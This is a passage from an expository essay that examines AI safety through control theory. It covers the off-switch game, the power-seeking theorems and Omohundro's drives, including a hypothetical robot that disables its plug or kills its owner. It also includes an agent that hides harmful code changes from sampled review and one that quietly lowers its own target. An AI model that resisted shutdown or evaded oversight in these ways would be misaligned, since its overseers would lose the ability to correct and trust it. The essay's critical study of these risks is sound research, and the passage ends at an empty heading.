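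The other objection is harder to answer. STPA was developed for components that have no stake in the outcome. The lander's legs produced a false signal because of the way they opened, and they would have done so whatever the engineers were checking. They resemble Wiener's Augustinian devil, his term for the disorder of nature, which does not try to deceive an opponent.

Unlike a component that fails by accident, an agent that works against its constraints can evade checks. Suppose a reviewer checks one in ten of an agent's code changes, chosen at random, and five of the changes are harmful. If the harm is accidental, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the agent can tell which changes the reviewer will check and keeps the harmful ones out of that group, the chance is zero, even though the control structure is the same. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limit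 for their third method, which assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions.

Safety engineers can respond by assuming the worst, as designers of robust controllers do. Mylius's scenario already includes an agent that might deceive its supervisors, and an analyst can ask what would happen if the agent tried to get round each safeguard. This is sensible, but a worst-case design needs a limit on what the worst case can be. An aircraft designer can measure how much the effect of a tail surface varies, whereas the limit for an agent depends on its abilities, which change with every new model.

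STPA also cannot be used to estimate how likely the worst case is. Its loss scenarios can include both "the valve sticks" and "the agent ignores the order to stop". An engineer can look up a failure rate for the valve, but the likelihood that the agent ignores the order depends on whether stopping would interfere with its objective, and STPA includes no method for working that out.

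## The off switch and the power-seeking theorems

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued informally that being switched off would hinder an agent in pursuing almost any objective. From 2015, other researchers proved parts of this argument for simple models. Their theorems are among the first formal accounts of agent risk, in which the danger follows from the objective itself.

### A chess robot with a reason to stay on

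Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, begins with a robot built to play chess. The robot has a *utility function*, a formula that scores possible futures, in this case only by chess. It picks the action with the highest expected score. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. In the accompanying talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro adds that the robot will try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. In a later version, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), killing the roboticist becomes a subgoal if he keeps trying to unplug the robot, because its utility function includes no penalty for killing.

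Suppose the robot estimates that it will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and that there is a 5% chance its owner will unplug it tomorrow. Disabling the plug would take as long as winning two games, but it would prevent an expected loss of 50. The robot needs no survival instinct to make this calculation, and the result would be the same if it collected stamps. The General Problem Solver could not have made the calculation because it had no description of its own power switch.

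Critics had said that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Omohundro answered them, but his argument doesn't show how strong the reason is. If the chance of unplugging were 0.1%, disabling the plug would save one game and lose two. The argument also doesn't show how many goals give an AI a reason to resist, as chess does, or what happens if the goal includes the owner's wishes.

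A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning ahead. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The paper's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in the world that it can learn to expect. A learner is *safely interruptible* if it ends up acting as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, meets this definition without modification because it values an action using the best action that could follow.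 A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed and needs a small change. The proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes during training, though less and less often, so that the robot still tries every action. It also assumes that the designer wrote the right reward function.

### Letting a person decide

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to add to a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. Their best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the robot a different kind of goal. The robot tries to produce value for a person but does not know exactly what she values.

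The robot has three options. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If she knows what the action is worth and chooses well, she allows it only when it is good. Waiting is then worth

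0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is 6 − 2 = 4, the expected loss that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. I. J. Good, who had hoped for a docile ultraintelligent machine, also gave his name to a theorem that free information never has negative value to an agent that maximises expected utility. The person's decision is the free information in the off-switch game.

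Her role in the loop therefore differs from that of the gunner, whom Wiener treated as a component with delays and habits. The robot uses her choice as evidence about its purpose. Her goal is still set from outside the loop, and only the robot's estimate of it changes.

The result depends on the connection between her choice and the action's value. If lightning trips the switch half the time, regardless of what the action is worth, waiting is worth only half of 2, so the robot does better to disable the switch.

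### An erring person and a confident robot

People make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), and waiting is worth 10(p − e). When p is at least one half, the robot waits only if

e < 1 − p.

In other words, the person must make mistakes less often than the robot expects its action to be harmful. With the original 60% confidence, the robot defers to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time. As its confidence rises, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

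| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Robot's choice if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | wait |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | wait |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | act |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | act |

A robot that is completely certain never gains anything by waiting, and even the smallest chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Disabling it is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

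But a robot can be too confident. If it believes the figure is 99% when the true figure is 60%, it acts at once and earns 2 on average, although waiting would have earned 5. The robot bypasses the person, who is usually right, because of its mistaken belief about its objective, even though none of its parts has failed.

The paper also treats a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

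incentive to wait = σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot).

More uncertainty raises the first term. If she chooses at random, that term is zero, and the robot prefers not to wait unless μ is also zero.

Making the robot as unsure as possible would make it safer but less useful, because it also has to choose which action to propose. Suppose it has ten possible actions. One has a 60% chance of being worth +10, the other nine each have a 30% chance, and each is worth −10 otherwise. If a human blocks every bad action, a robot that uses its evidence proposes the action with the 60% chance and gains an average of 6. A robot that ignores its evidence and proposes an action at random gains an average of 3.3. With only two actions, one of each kind, the random robot would average 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same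 pattern in simulations, where the loss grew with the number of actions.

They also point out that their robot can learn about its objective only from the person at the switch. If it could find out the action's true value another way, it could disable the switch, run its own test and earn 6, which is more than the 5 it would get by deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time.

Later versions of the game still depend on human judgement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) starts from the observation that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot estimates her utilities from it. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about them. That uncertainty is not enough on its own, as the 40% limit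 above also shows.

### Power as average attainable value

The off-switch game concerns one robot with one kind of goal, but Omohundro had made a claim about most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of that claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they posted in 2019 and published at a conference in 2021.

They work with Markov decision processes but leave the reward function open. The environment is fixed, and the question is which actions are best under most of the reward functions an agent might have. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it with a quantity they write as POWER:

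POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

For a given reward function, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can collect afterward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. The average is over all the reward functions under consideration.

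Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one final state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right branch lets it choose between two final states, B and C. The three states' rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The agent gets an average of 1/2 on the left, where it must take A, and 2/3 on the right, where it can take the better of B and C. These averages are the POWER of the two positions.

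If the agent's reward depends only on its final state, it goes to the best one. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be best, and two of them are on the right branch, so going right is the better choice two-thirds of the time.

The two-in-three result also holds without random rewards. Any three different rewards, such as 3, 1 and 0, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. A gets the highest reward in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four. In the theorems, "most" refers to this kind of count, of how many of a reward function's rearrangements favour each branch.

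### The symmetry condition

To show that one branch offers more than another in larger environments, Turner and colleagues require the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one. This means that swapping certain pairs of states must turn every future available on the smaller branch into a future available on the larger one. In the example, swapping A with B does this. They also require that the agent cannot reach either branch's states by another route.

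The proof pairs up reward functions. If a function makes A better than both B and C, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a function that makes B best and so favours the right branch. Each function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right. The functions that make C best also favour the right, and none of them is in a pair, so more functions favour the right than the left.

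A second theorem requires less symmetry. It concerns a patient agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the states where it settles matter. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of 99 other states, and all 100 rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is best only one time in a hundred. Under the rules of Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch you leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other places to settle. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

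The theorem applies to any single resting place. For example, a robot that moves around a room also tends not to settle in the exact centre of the floor. But it can cross the centre and leave again, whereas it cannot leave shutdown.

Seeking POWER is not always the best action, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. Going north leads to a position from which the agent can reach three final states, while going north-east leads straight to two of those three. The northern position has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But two times in three the best state is one of the pair, and the agent reaches it sooner by going north-east. Seeking POWER can also be harmless. In a room with a vase, the theory suggests that most reward functions favour leaving the vase intact, because breaking it rules out some possible futures.

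### Controllability and empowerment

Control engineers had long had a way to ask what a controller can reach. Kalman introduced *controllability* in 1960, along with his work on optimal control. A plant is controllable if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. For the linear plant

rate of x = Ax + Bu,

with n state variables, the test is whether the table [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] contains n independent columns.

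Suppose one valve heats two identical rooms, and each room loses heat at a rate equal to its temperature above the outside. Then B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1). The second column is the first with its sign reversed, so the plant is not controllable. The operator cannot change how fast a temperature difference between the rooms shrinks. If one room loses heat twice as fast, AB becomes (−1, −2), and the operator can reach any pair of temperatures at a chosen moment, provided the valve has no limits.

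Controllability is a yes-or-no property that involves neither rewards nor probabilities. Engineers want a plant to be controllable so that the controller can carry out whatever goal the designer gives it. In the power-seeking theorems, an agent has a reason to acquire and keep a similar ability.

*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, comes closer to POWER. It measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to its own sensors some number of steps later, in bits. When actions have certain results, this is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. The table compares the measures for a branch with k final states, when the alternative is a single shutdown state:

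| Final states on the branch | Empowerment at the choice point | POWER | Share of reward functions that favour the branch over shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 80% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.99 | 99% |

The last two columns match because the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Another distribution would change POWER but not the share, as long as the rewards stayed independent, identically distributed and free of ties.

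Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because someone has to choose the number of steps. In one of their examples, its value keeps alternating as that number increases, depending on whether the number is odd or even. Empowerment can also give the same score to a position where one choice fixes a later one as to a position where the agent can make both freely. They accept that a modified definition might handle these cases. None of the three measures accounts for what the agent will do with the options it has. POWER comes closest because it includes rewards, but it averages over them.

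### Trained systems are not random draws

The theorems weight every rearrangement of a reward function equally. Developers do not choose reward functions that way, and Turner and colleagues accept that this ignores what people know about how designers work. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real agents see only part of their surroundings, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

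POWER is defined using optimal policies, even if the agent doesn't know them. Some policy always picks the winning lottery ticket, but a ticket buyer doesn't have the power to win in the ordinary sense. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a second version of POWER, based on the best policies an agent actually knows. By that measure, an agent can gain power by going to a place with fewer options if it knows how to use them.

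The philosopher David Thorstad develops the point about equal votes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that we can't infer how an agent will behave from a theorem about rearrangements of its values. He uses himself as an example, valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal, but he would be no more dangerous than before.

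Suppose a developer trains an agent to accept shutdown, and 90% of the time the resulting goal ranks shutdown highest. In the other 10%, the goal is as random as in the theorem. With two other final states, the agent avoids shutdown in 10% × 2/3, or about 7%, of cases. With a thousand others, it still does so in only about 10%. The theorem can help predict what happens when training fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Even those predictions may not hold, because real failures may not resemble random rearrangements.

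Turner himself later raised a more basic doubt in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argued that reward is a signal that shapes a network during training and need not become the network's goal. If he is right, a theorem about the best policies for a reward function may have little bearing on a system trained with that function. Other researchers have tried to bring the theorems closer to practice. According to Thorstad, most of the later theorems build on Turner's model, including one in Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

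### How many ways there are to be off

A modeller's choices can reverse the result. In the example with the fork, if A is shutdown, the agent avoids it two times in three. Suppose the only change is a small lamp that can stay lit in any of four colours after the machine switches off, and the modeller counts each colour as a different final state. Shutdown then has four final states and the alternative has two. By the same argument, the agent then chooses shutdown two times in three.

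Thorstad makes this objection by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary large network of harmless states. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and inside it can do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering is the best choice under most reward functions. If that is right, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this means no longer using the number of states to predict behaviour.

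The second reply is more plausible, since few goals depend on the colour of a lamp. But it requires the modeller to know something about the agent's goals before deciding which states to count separately. Turner's theorem holds for any given list of states, but it can't justify the choice of list.

### Ranking choices without counting states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a more general approach and drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in any finite tree of choices and chance events, and treats a position as the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can bring about from there. The agent's goals are random, and the only restrictions are that they favour no outcome in advance, that no pattern of preferences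 is ruled out and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

He defines "more power" in four ways and proves how well each one predicts an agent's choice:

| When one position has more power than another | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Chooses power more often than not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses power |
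| It offers all the other's lotteries and more, after someone relabels the outcomes | Chooses power at least half the time |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction, after relabelling | Chooses power more often than not |

The proofs for the first two rows do not depend on treating all outcomes alike, so they avoid much of the trouble with lamps and Dreamland. They also give some support to Omohundro. If an agent that stays on can always get the results of being off by doing nothing, then staying on offers at least as many lotteries as being off. The same goes for free information, which an agent can always ignore. But these definitions are strict. Most real choices rule something out, and Tarsney expects few options to be related so simply.

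He then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leave the others at a sixth each.

An agent that is happy with any outcome but one wants the power to prevent that outcome. It scores 1 with the first option, which lets it rule the outcome out, and 5/6 with the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome wants the power to bring it about, and scores 1/3 with the first option and 1/2 with the second. Nobody can say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

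### From keeping options open to catastrophe

An agent can keep its options open without threatening humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs this third claim, which is stronger than the other two. Money helps with many of his goals, Thorstad writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank.

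Turner's theorems support the first claim and, for agents that act optimally on random rewards, part of the second. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else. An agent might avoid shutdown to pursue a benign goal, such as saving the whales. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

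Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so polite that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them asked for, so each has complete power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different toppings and will not give way. An AI system whose goals differ from its owner's is in that position when the owner tries to switch it off.

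Thorstad's suggestion that moral understanding makes extreme goals unlikely is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan in conversation, but not what a system would do while pursuing a task with tools. If agents taking a test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test's scorer worked, they would be seeking access as a means to a narrow end, as Omohundro would expect. But the case couldn't confirm or refute a theorem about most reward functions.

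The gap between useful power and catastrophic power is smallest for an agent that could get near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than to have it. But an attempt to get it might fail. Suppose near-absolute power would be worth 0.99 to an agent on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. If the agent can expect 0.7 by cooperating, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 71%. If it can expect only 0.2, a chance just over 20% is enough. Among many strong rivals, the agent would have a low chance of success and a lot to lose by failing, and Tarsney thinks the theory would then predict relatively little about what it does.

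## Agents that can change their own goals and controllers

The power-seeking theorems compare agents with different reward functions, but each agent keeps the function it starts with. In the earlier engineering cases, too, someone outside the machine fixed the goal, as Ashby did when he set the homeostat's limits. An AI agent that plans its own work may revise its goal while it runs, and may also replace the controller that pursues that goal. Replacing the controller is easier to analyse, and control theorists worked out much of the theory for this in the 1990s.

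### Two stable controllers that fail together

*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) defines a *switched system* as a family of subsystems with a rule for switching between them. Such a system can be unstable even if every subsystem is stable.

Suppose a plant has two errors, x and y, and a computer acts on them once a second. Controller 1 sets y to zero and x to twice the old value of y. Controller 2 sets x to zero and y to twice the old value of x. As matrices, with a semicolon between the rows, they are

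A₁ = [0 2; 0 0] and A₂ = [0 0; 2 0].

The table shows the errors (x, y) when both start at 1:

| Step | Controller 1 only | Controller 2 only | Alternating, starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |

Either controller alone removes every error in two steps. Each would pass a test on its own, since stability in a system that moves in steps requires every root to be smaller than 1 in size, and with either controller alone all the roots are zero. But when the computer alternates between them, each controller moves the error to the place where the other will double it, so the error grows fourfold every two steps.

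A test for the pair has to cover every possible sequence. In 1960 Rota and Strang defined the *joint spectral radius*, the fastest average growth per step that any sequence of the matrices can produce in the long run. As *Polynomial Norms* (2017) explains, the system is stable under all switching exactly when this number is below 1. For these two controllers it is 2, so some switching sequences make the system unstable.

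### How long to wait before switching

The errors in the example grow only because the computer switches at every step. If each controller had to run for at least two steps, the errors would reach zero before the first switch. Engineers call this minimum time between switches the *dwell time*. *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) credits the idea to Morse in 1996. Hespanha and Morse relaxed the requirement in 1999 to an *average* dwell time, which allows a few quick switches if longer waits at other times make up for them.

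An engineer can calculate a sufficient waiting time with Lyapunov's method. Each controller has its own energy-like quantity V, which shrinks at a rate γ while that controller runs. After a switch the engineer must use the other controller's V, which may be up to ν times as large for the same state of the plant. The system is therefore stable if

average time between switches > (ln ν)/γ.

With γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2, the limit is 1.3 seconds. From one switch to the next, V may grow by up to 20% if the system switches every second, but it falls by at least 35% if the system switches every two seconds.

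### Agency as authority over the controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this theory to AI agents. They define agency as the authority to change, at run time, the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow that connects the parts, and the goal. They distinguish agency from autonomy, which means running without outside help. Watt's governor is fully autonomous but has no agency in this sense, because it cannot change its own rule.

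They divide agency into five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it. A delivery van's control system could have any of them:

| Level | What the AI can change while it runs | Example in the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | It keeps its distance from other vehicles by a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | It learns that a full load weakens the brakes, and brakes earlier |
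| 3 | Which controller, tool or goal it uses, from a prepared list | It calls a route planner when its predicted error grows too large |
| 4 | How the parts connect | It adds a position estimator between the camera and the planner in fog |
| 5 | The goal and the design of the controller | It stops aiming for punctual delivery and starts aiming to save fuel |

The MH-96, which adjusted its own gain in the X-15, would be at Level 2. The homeostat comes closest to Level 3, since it switched between wirings that Ashby had prepared.

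Maxwell's equations describe the motion of an engine and its governor, whereas Eslami and Yu describe a state with six parts: the plant, the agent's memory, its parameters, the controller in use, the workflow and the goal. Because the goal is part of the state, it is set inside the loop and can depend on what the plant does or what a tool returns, usually after a delay. But even at Level 5, the designer decides before deployment which goals and designs the agent may adopt.

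### A shared budget for stability

Each of these powers can make the loop less stable. Eslami and Yu's main condition adds up the effects:

natural decay rate > cost of adaptation + cost of revising goals and designs + cost of delay + cost of switching controllers + cost of rearranging the workflow.

The left side is γ, the rate at which disturbances would die out if the agent changed nothing. On the right, the terms for adaptation and for revising goals and designs are each a speed of change multiplied by a sensitivity. The delay term is the longest total delay, in seconds, multiplied by a sensitivity. The terms for switching and rearranging are each (ln ν)/(average time), as in the dwell-time rule. The agent can adapt faster only if it switches less often or responds with less delay.

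In the simulations that combine these effects, the plant has two state variables and the agent switches between two controllers. Each switch also changes the workflow, so a single term covers the cost of both changes.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 (0.03 s) | 0.500 (0.20 s) |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 (every 4 s) | 1.971 (every 0.4 s) |
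| Margin left | +0.217 | −4.662 |

Suppose the delay in the stable run rises to 0.15 seconds because the agent consults a slower tool. The loss from delay is then 0.375, and the agent must wait about seven seconds between switches to keep the guarantee. Once the delay passes 0.2 seconds, no waiting time is long enough. A language model often takes longer than that to answer, but a slower plant, such as a heated building, could tolerate much more delay.

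A designer can enforce the waiting time with *hysteresis*, the method that keeps a thermostat from rapidly switching on and off. The agent switches to one controller when a score reaches +h and switches back only when the score falls to −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. With h = 0.4 and M = 0.5, that is 1.6 seconds.

Eslami and Yu point out that separate modules may control different terms of the budget. If a learning module, a planner and a supervisor each use 40% of it, each may look cautious to its own designer, but together they exceed it by 20%.

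### What the proofs cover

The results for adaptation with switching and for delay with switching extend standard theory. They apply to any plant, linear or not, for which the designer can find suitable functions V and bounds on the agent's behaviour. All the controllers must also hold the plant at the same resting point. A new goal usually moves that point, so these results don't cover an agent that changes its target speed.

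The theorem that includes changing goals has a more serious problem, because two of its assumptions conflict. The first is that V is at least a constant times the squared size of the whole state, including the numbers that describe the goal. The second is that V keeps shrinking at the rate γ while those numbers stay fixed. If a goal number stays at 3, V can never fall below 9 times that constant, so it cannot keep shrinking. Both assumptions can hold only if all the goal numbers and adapted parameters are zero. Under the theorem, the goal also settles at zero, a value fixed in advance, so the theorem would at most describe an agent that stops revising its goal.

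Measuring V from the current goal's resting point would probably repair this. One could then prove that the plant follows a goal that moves slowly enough. For example, if a van closes its speed gap at a rate of 25% a second and its goal rises by 0.5 m/s each second, its speed stays 2 m/s below the goal. But the theorem would apply equally to a van whose goal was rising to a reckless speed.

The simulations don't test a changing goal either, but they do support the warning about switching. Switching rapidly between two stable designs made the plant unstable, while switching slowly did not. Without adaptation or delay, the formula guarantees stability if switches are at least 1.30 seconds apart. Eslami and Yu put the simulated limit at about 1.2 seconds in their text and 1.35 in a caption. Only the lower figure fits the theory, because a limit of 1.35 would mean the loop was still unstable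 at intervals the formula guarantees are safe.

The evidence for the combined budget is weaker. In the printed equations the adapting parameter never affects the plant, so the unstable run cannot show that fast adaptation contributed to the instability. The value of γ also leaves out a delayed term that the equations add to both controllers. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slower controller's errors decay at only about 0.10 per second. In the stable run, the quantities the budget weighs against γ total 0.392, which is more than 0.10, so the budget, correctly applied, would not have guaranteed that run's stability. The two runs are therefore poor evidence that the condition's sign predicts stability, though they don't refute the condition, which is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

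### A loop that closes the gap by lowering the goal

A goal inside the loop can also fail in a way that stability analysis would miss. Suppose an AI agent has a goal of inspecting 100 welds a day but manages only 60. It raises its output at a rate equal to the gap, and it lowers its goal at the same rate because it treats a missed target as a sign that the target was unrealistic. Output and goal meet at 80, which closes the gap but leaves the agent 20 welds a day short of its original goal.

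The gap closes twice as fast as it would with a fixed goal, so anyone watching only the gap would think the agent had improved. If a broken lamp later cuts output to 70, output and goal settle at 75, and the agent does not return to 80 when someone replaces the lamp. Samuel had prevented a similar failure in his checkers program, which could have made its two scores agree by setting every weight to zero.

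Omohundro expected a rational agent to protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. The weld inspector, by contrast, has a rule that lowers its goal automatically, without checking whether the lower goal serves the original one.

### Control as the power to set goals

Whether the factory has lost control depends on what its manager wanted. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. They list four requirements, which the manager would have to meet as follows:

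- She can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- She has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- She has enough possible responses for the disturbances she faces, which is Ashby's requisite variety.
- The goals of the people and machines she relies on agree sufficiently with hers.

The weld inspector does not meet the last requirement. If it reports only the gap, it also does not meet the second, because the manager cannot see that the goal has fallen.

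Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal an *entity* and whatever achieves it a *system*. A thermostat is only a system. A delivery company's drivers are part of the company's system, but they are also entities with their own goals. The company cannot rewrite those goals, so it uses pay and rules to influence the drivers. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. An agent at Eslami and Yu's Level 5 could therefore be in much the same position as a driver. More freedom would help the agent deal with unexpected events but also give it more ways to act against its owner's goals.

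Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may be unable to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI has taken it over. The definition is therefore useful for describing harms from fairly weak systems, which accounts of AI takeover tend to leave out.

The definition is less useful for measuring control, because Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on context. If people gave up their ambitions one by one as machines took over their work, they might still reliably achieve the modest goals they had left. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a loss of control, but they offer no general test to distinguish them. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment,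 which is more than the theorem proves.

### Correcting a system that redesigns itself

Good's docile machine would probably not stay docile through a hundred redesigns unless someone corrected it along the way. A 2025 proposal treats alignment during self-improvement as a feedback problem. A spacecraft reaches Mars because its controllers measure and correct its course during the flight; even a perfect launch angle would not be enough. Similarly, developers would start with a reasonably well-aligned system, test it after each redesign and correct any drift.

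Suppose each redesign increases a system's deviation from its intended goals by 10%. After 50 redesigns, the deviation is 117 times as large. If the developers remove 30% of the deviation after every redesign, it shrinks by 23% a round and falls below a tenth of its original size after nine rounds. They don't need an exact model to do this, but they need to know that their correction is in the right direction. Unlike the builders of steam engines, they can also pause the system between rounds, which avoids the delays that cause hunting.

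But the developers can correct only the deviations their tests detect, and any others would still grow 117-fold. Errors in a spacecraft don't adapt to its instruments, but developers who retrain a system until it passes their tests may be left with the deviations that the tests miss. Pausing also works only if the system accepts it, which in the off-switch game depended on the robot's uncertainty and the person's error rate.

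### Perrier's ten layers

Perrier wants to give such corrections a mathematical basis and argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment. Perrier's "Alignment Control Stack" sorts the places where people can measure and control an AI system into ten layers:

| Layer | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Memory that corrects its own errors |
| 2. System software | Limits on which files an agent can open |
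| 3. AI framework | A cap on the size of each training update |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing parts of the network |
| 5. Training process | Filtering the training data |
| 6. Behavioural output | Blocking harmful answers |
| 7. Interpretability | Altering an internal component that causes a behaviour |
| 8. Preference and reward | Training on people's judgements of answers |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rules for communication between agents |
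| 10. Societal impact | Legislation |

The scheme helps show where one control depends on another. Poor training data in Layer 5 can make a filter in Layer 6 ineffective, and a harm that regulators discover in Layer 10 may require changes to the training data. STPA also traces failures from machines up to managers and regulators, but Perrier wants to connect the layers with equations.

Perrier's worked example connects Layers 5 and 6. The state is the list of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes the weights by a chosen amount plus noise. A single score, such as toxicity, represents the model's behaviour and equals a known linear function of the weights plus more noise. Perrier applies LQG control to this system, using a Kalman filter to estimate the weights from the score.

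Perrier says this combination provably minimizes expected cost, but it works as described only for a model with one weight. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4, and no series of readings can distinguish them. If noise reaches both weights, the filter's uncertainty about the difference between them grows without limit, so the steady filter in Perrier's equations doesn't exist. Even when this filter exists, Doyle's counterexample applies, and the loop may have almost no margin for error in the model.

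The example also leaves out the hardest part, which is knowing how a model's weights combine to produce behaviour. It treats this as a known list of coefficients, but developers don't know it, even though they can read every weight of their own model. The example doesn't describe an agent that revises its own goal either, because the target score comes from a policy outside the loop.

Perrier also models two AI systems as players in a game, each with its own state and cost function. The equations describe strategies that neither player would change alone. A designer could use these equations to look for penalties that make cooperation stable, though Perrier concedes that the equations may be too hard to solve.

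### The missing model

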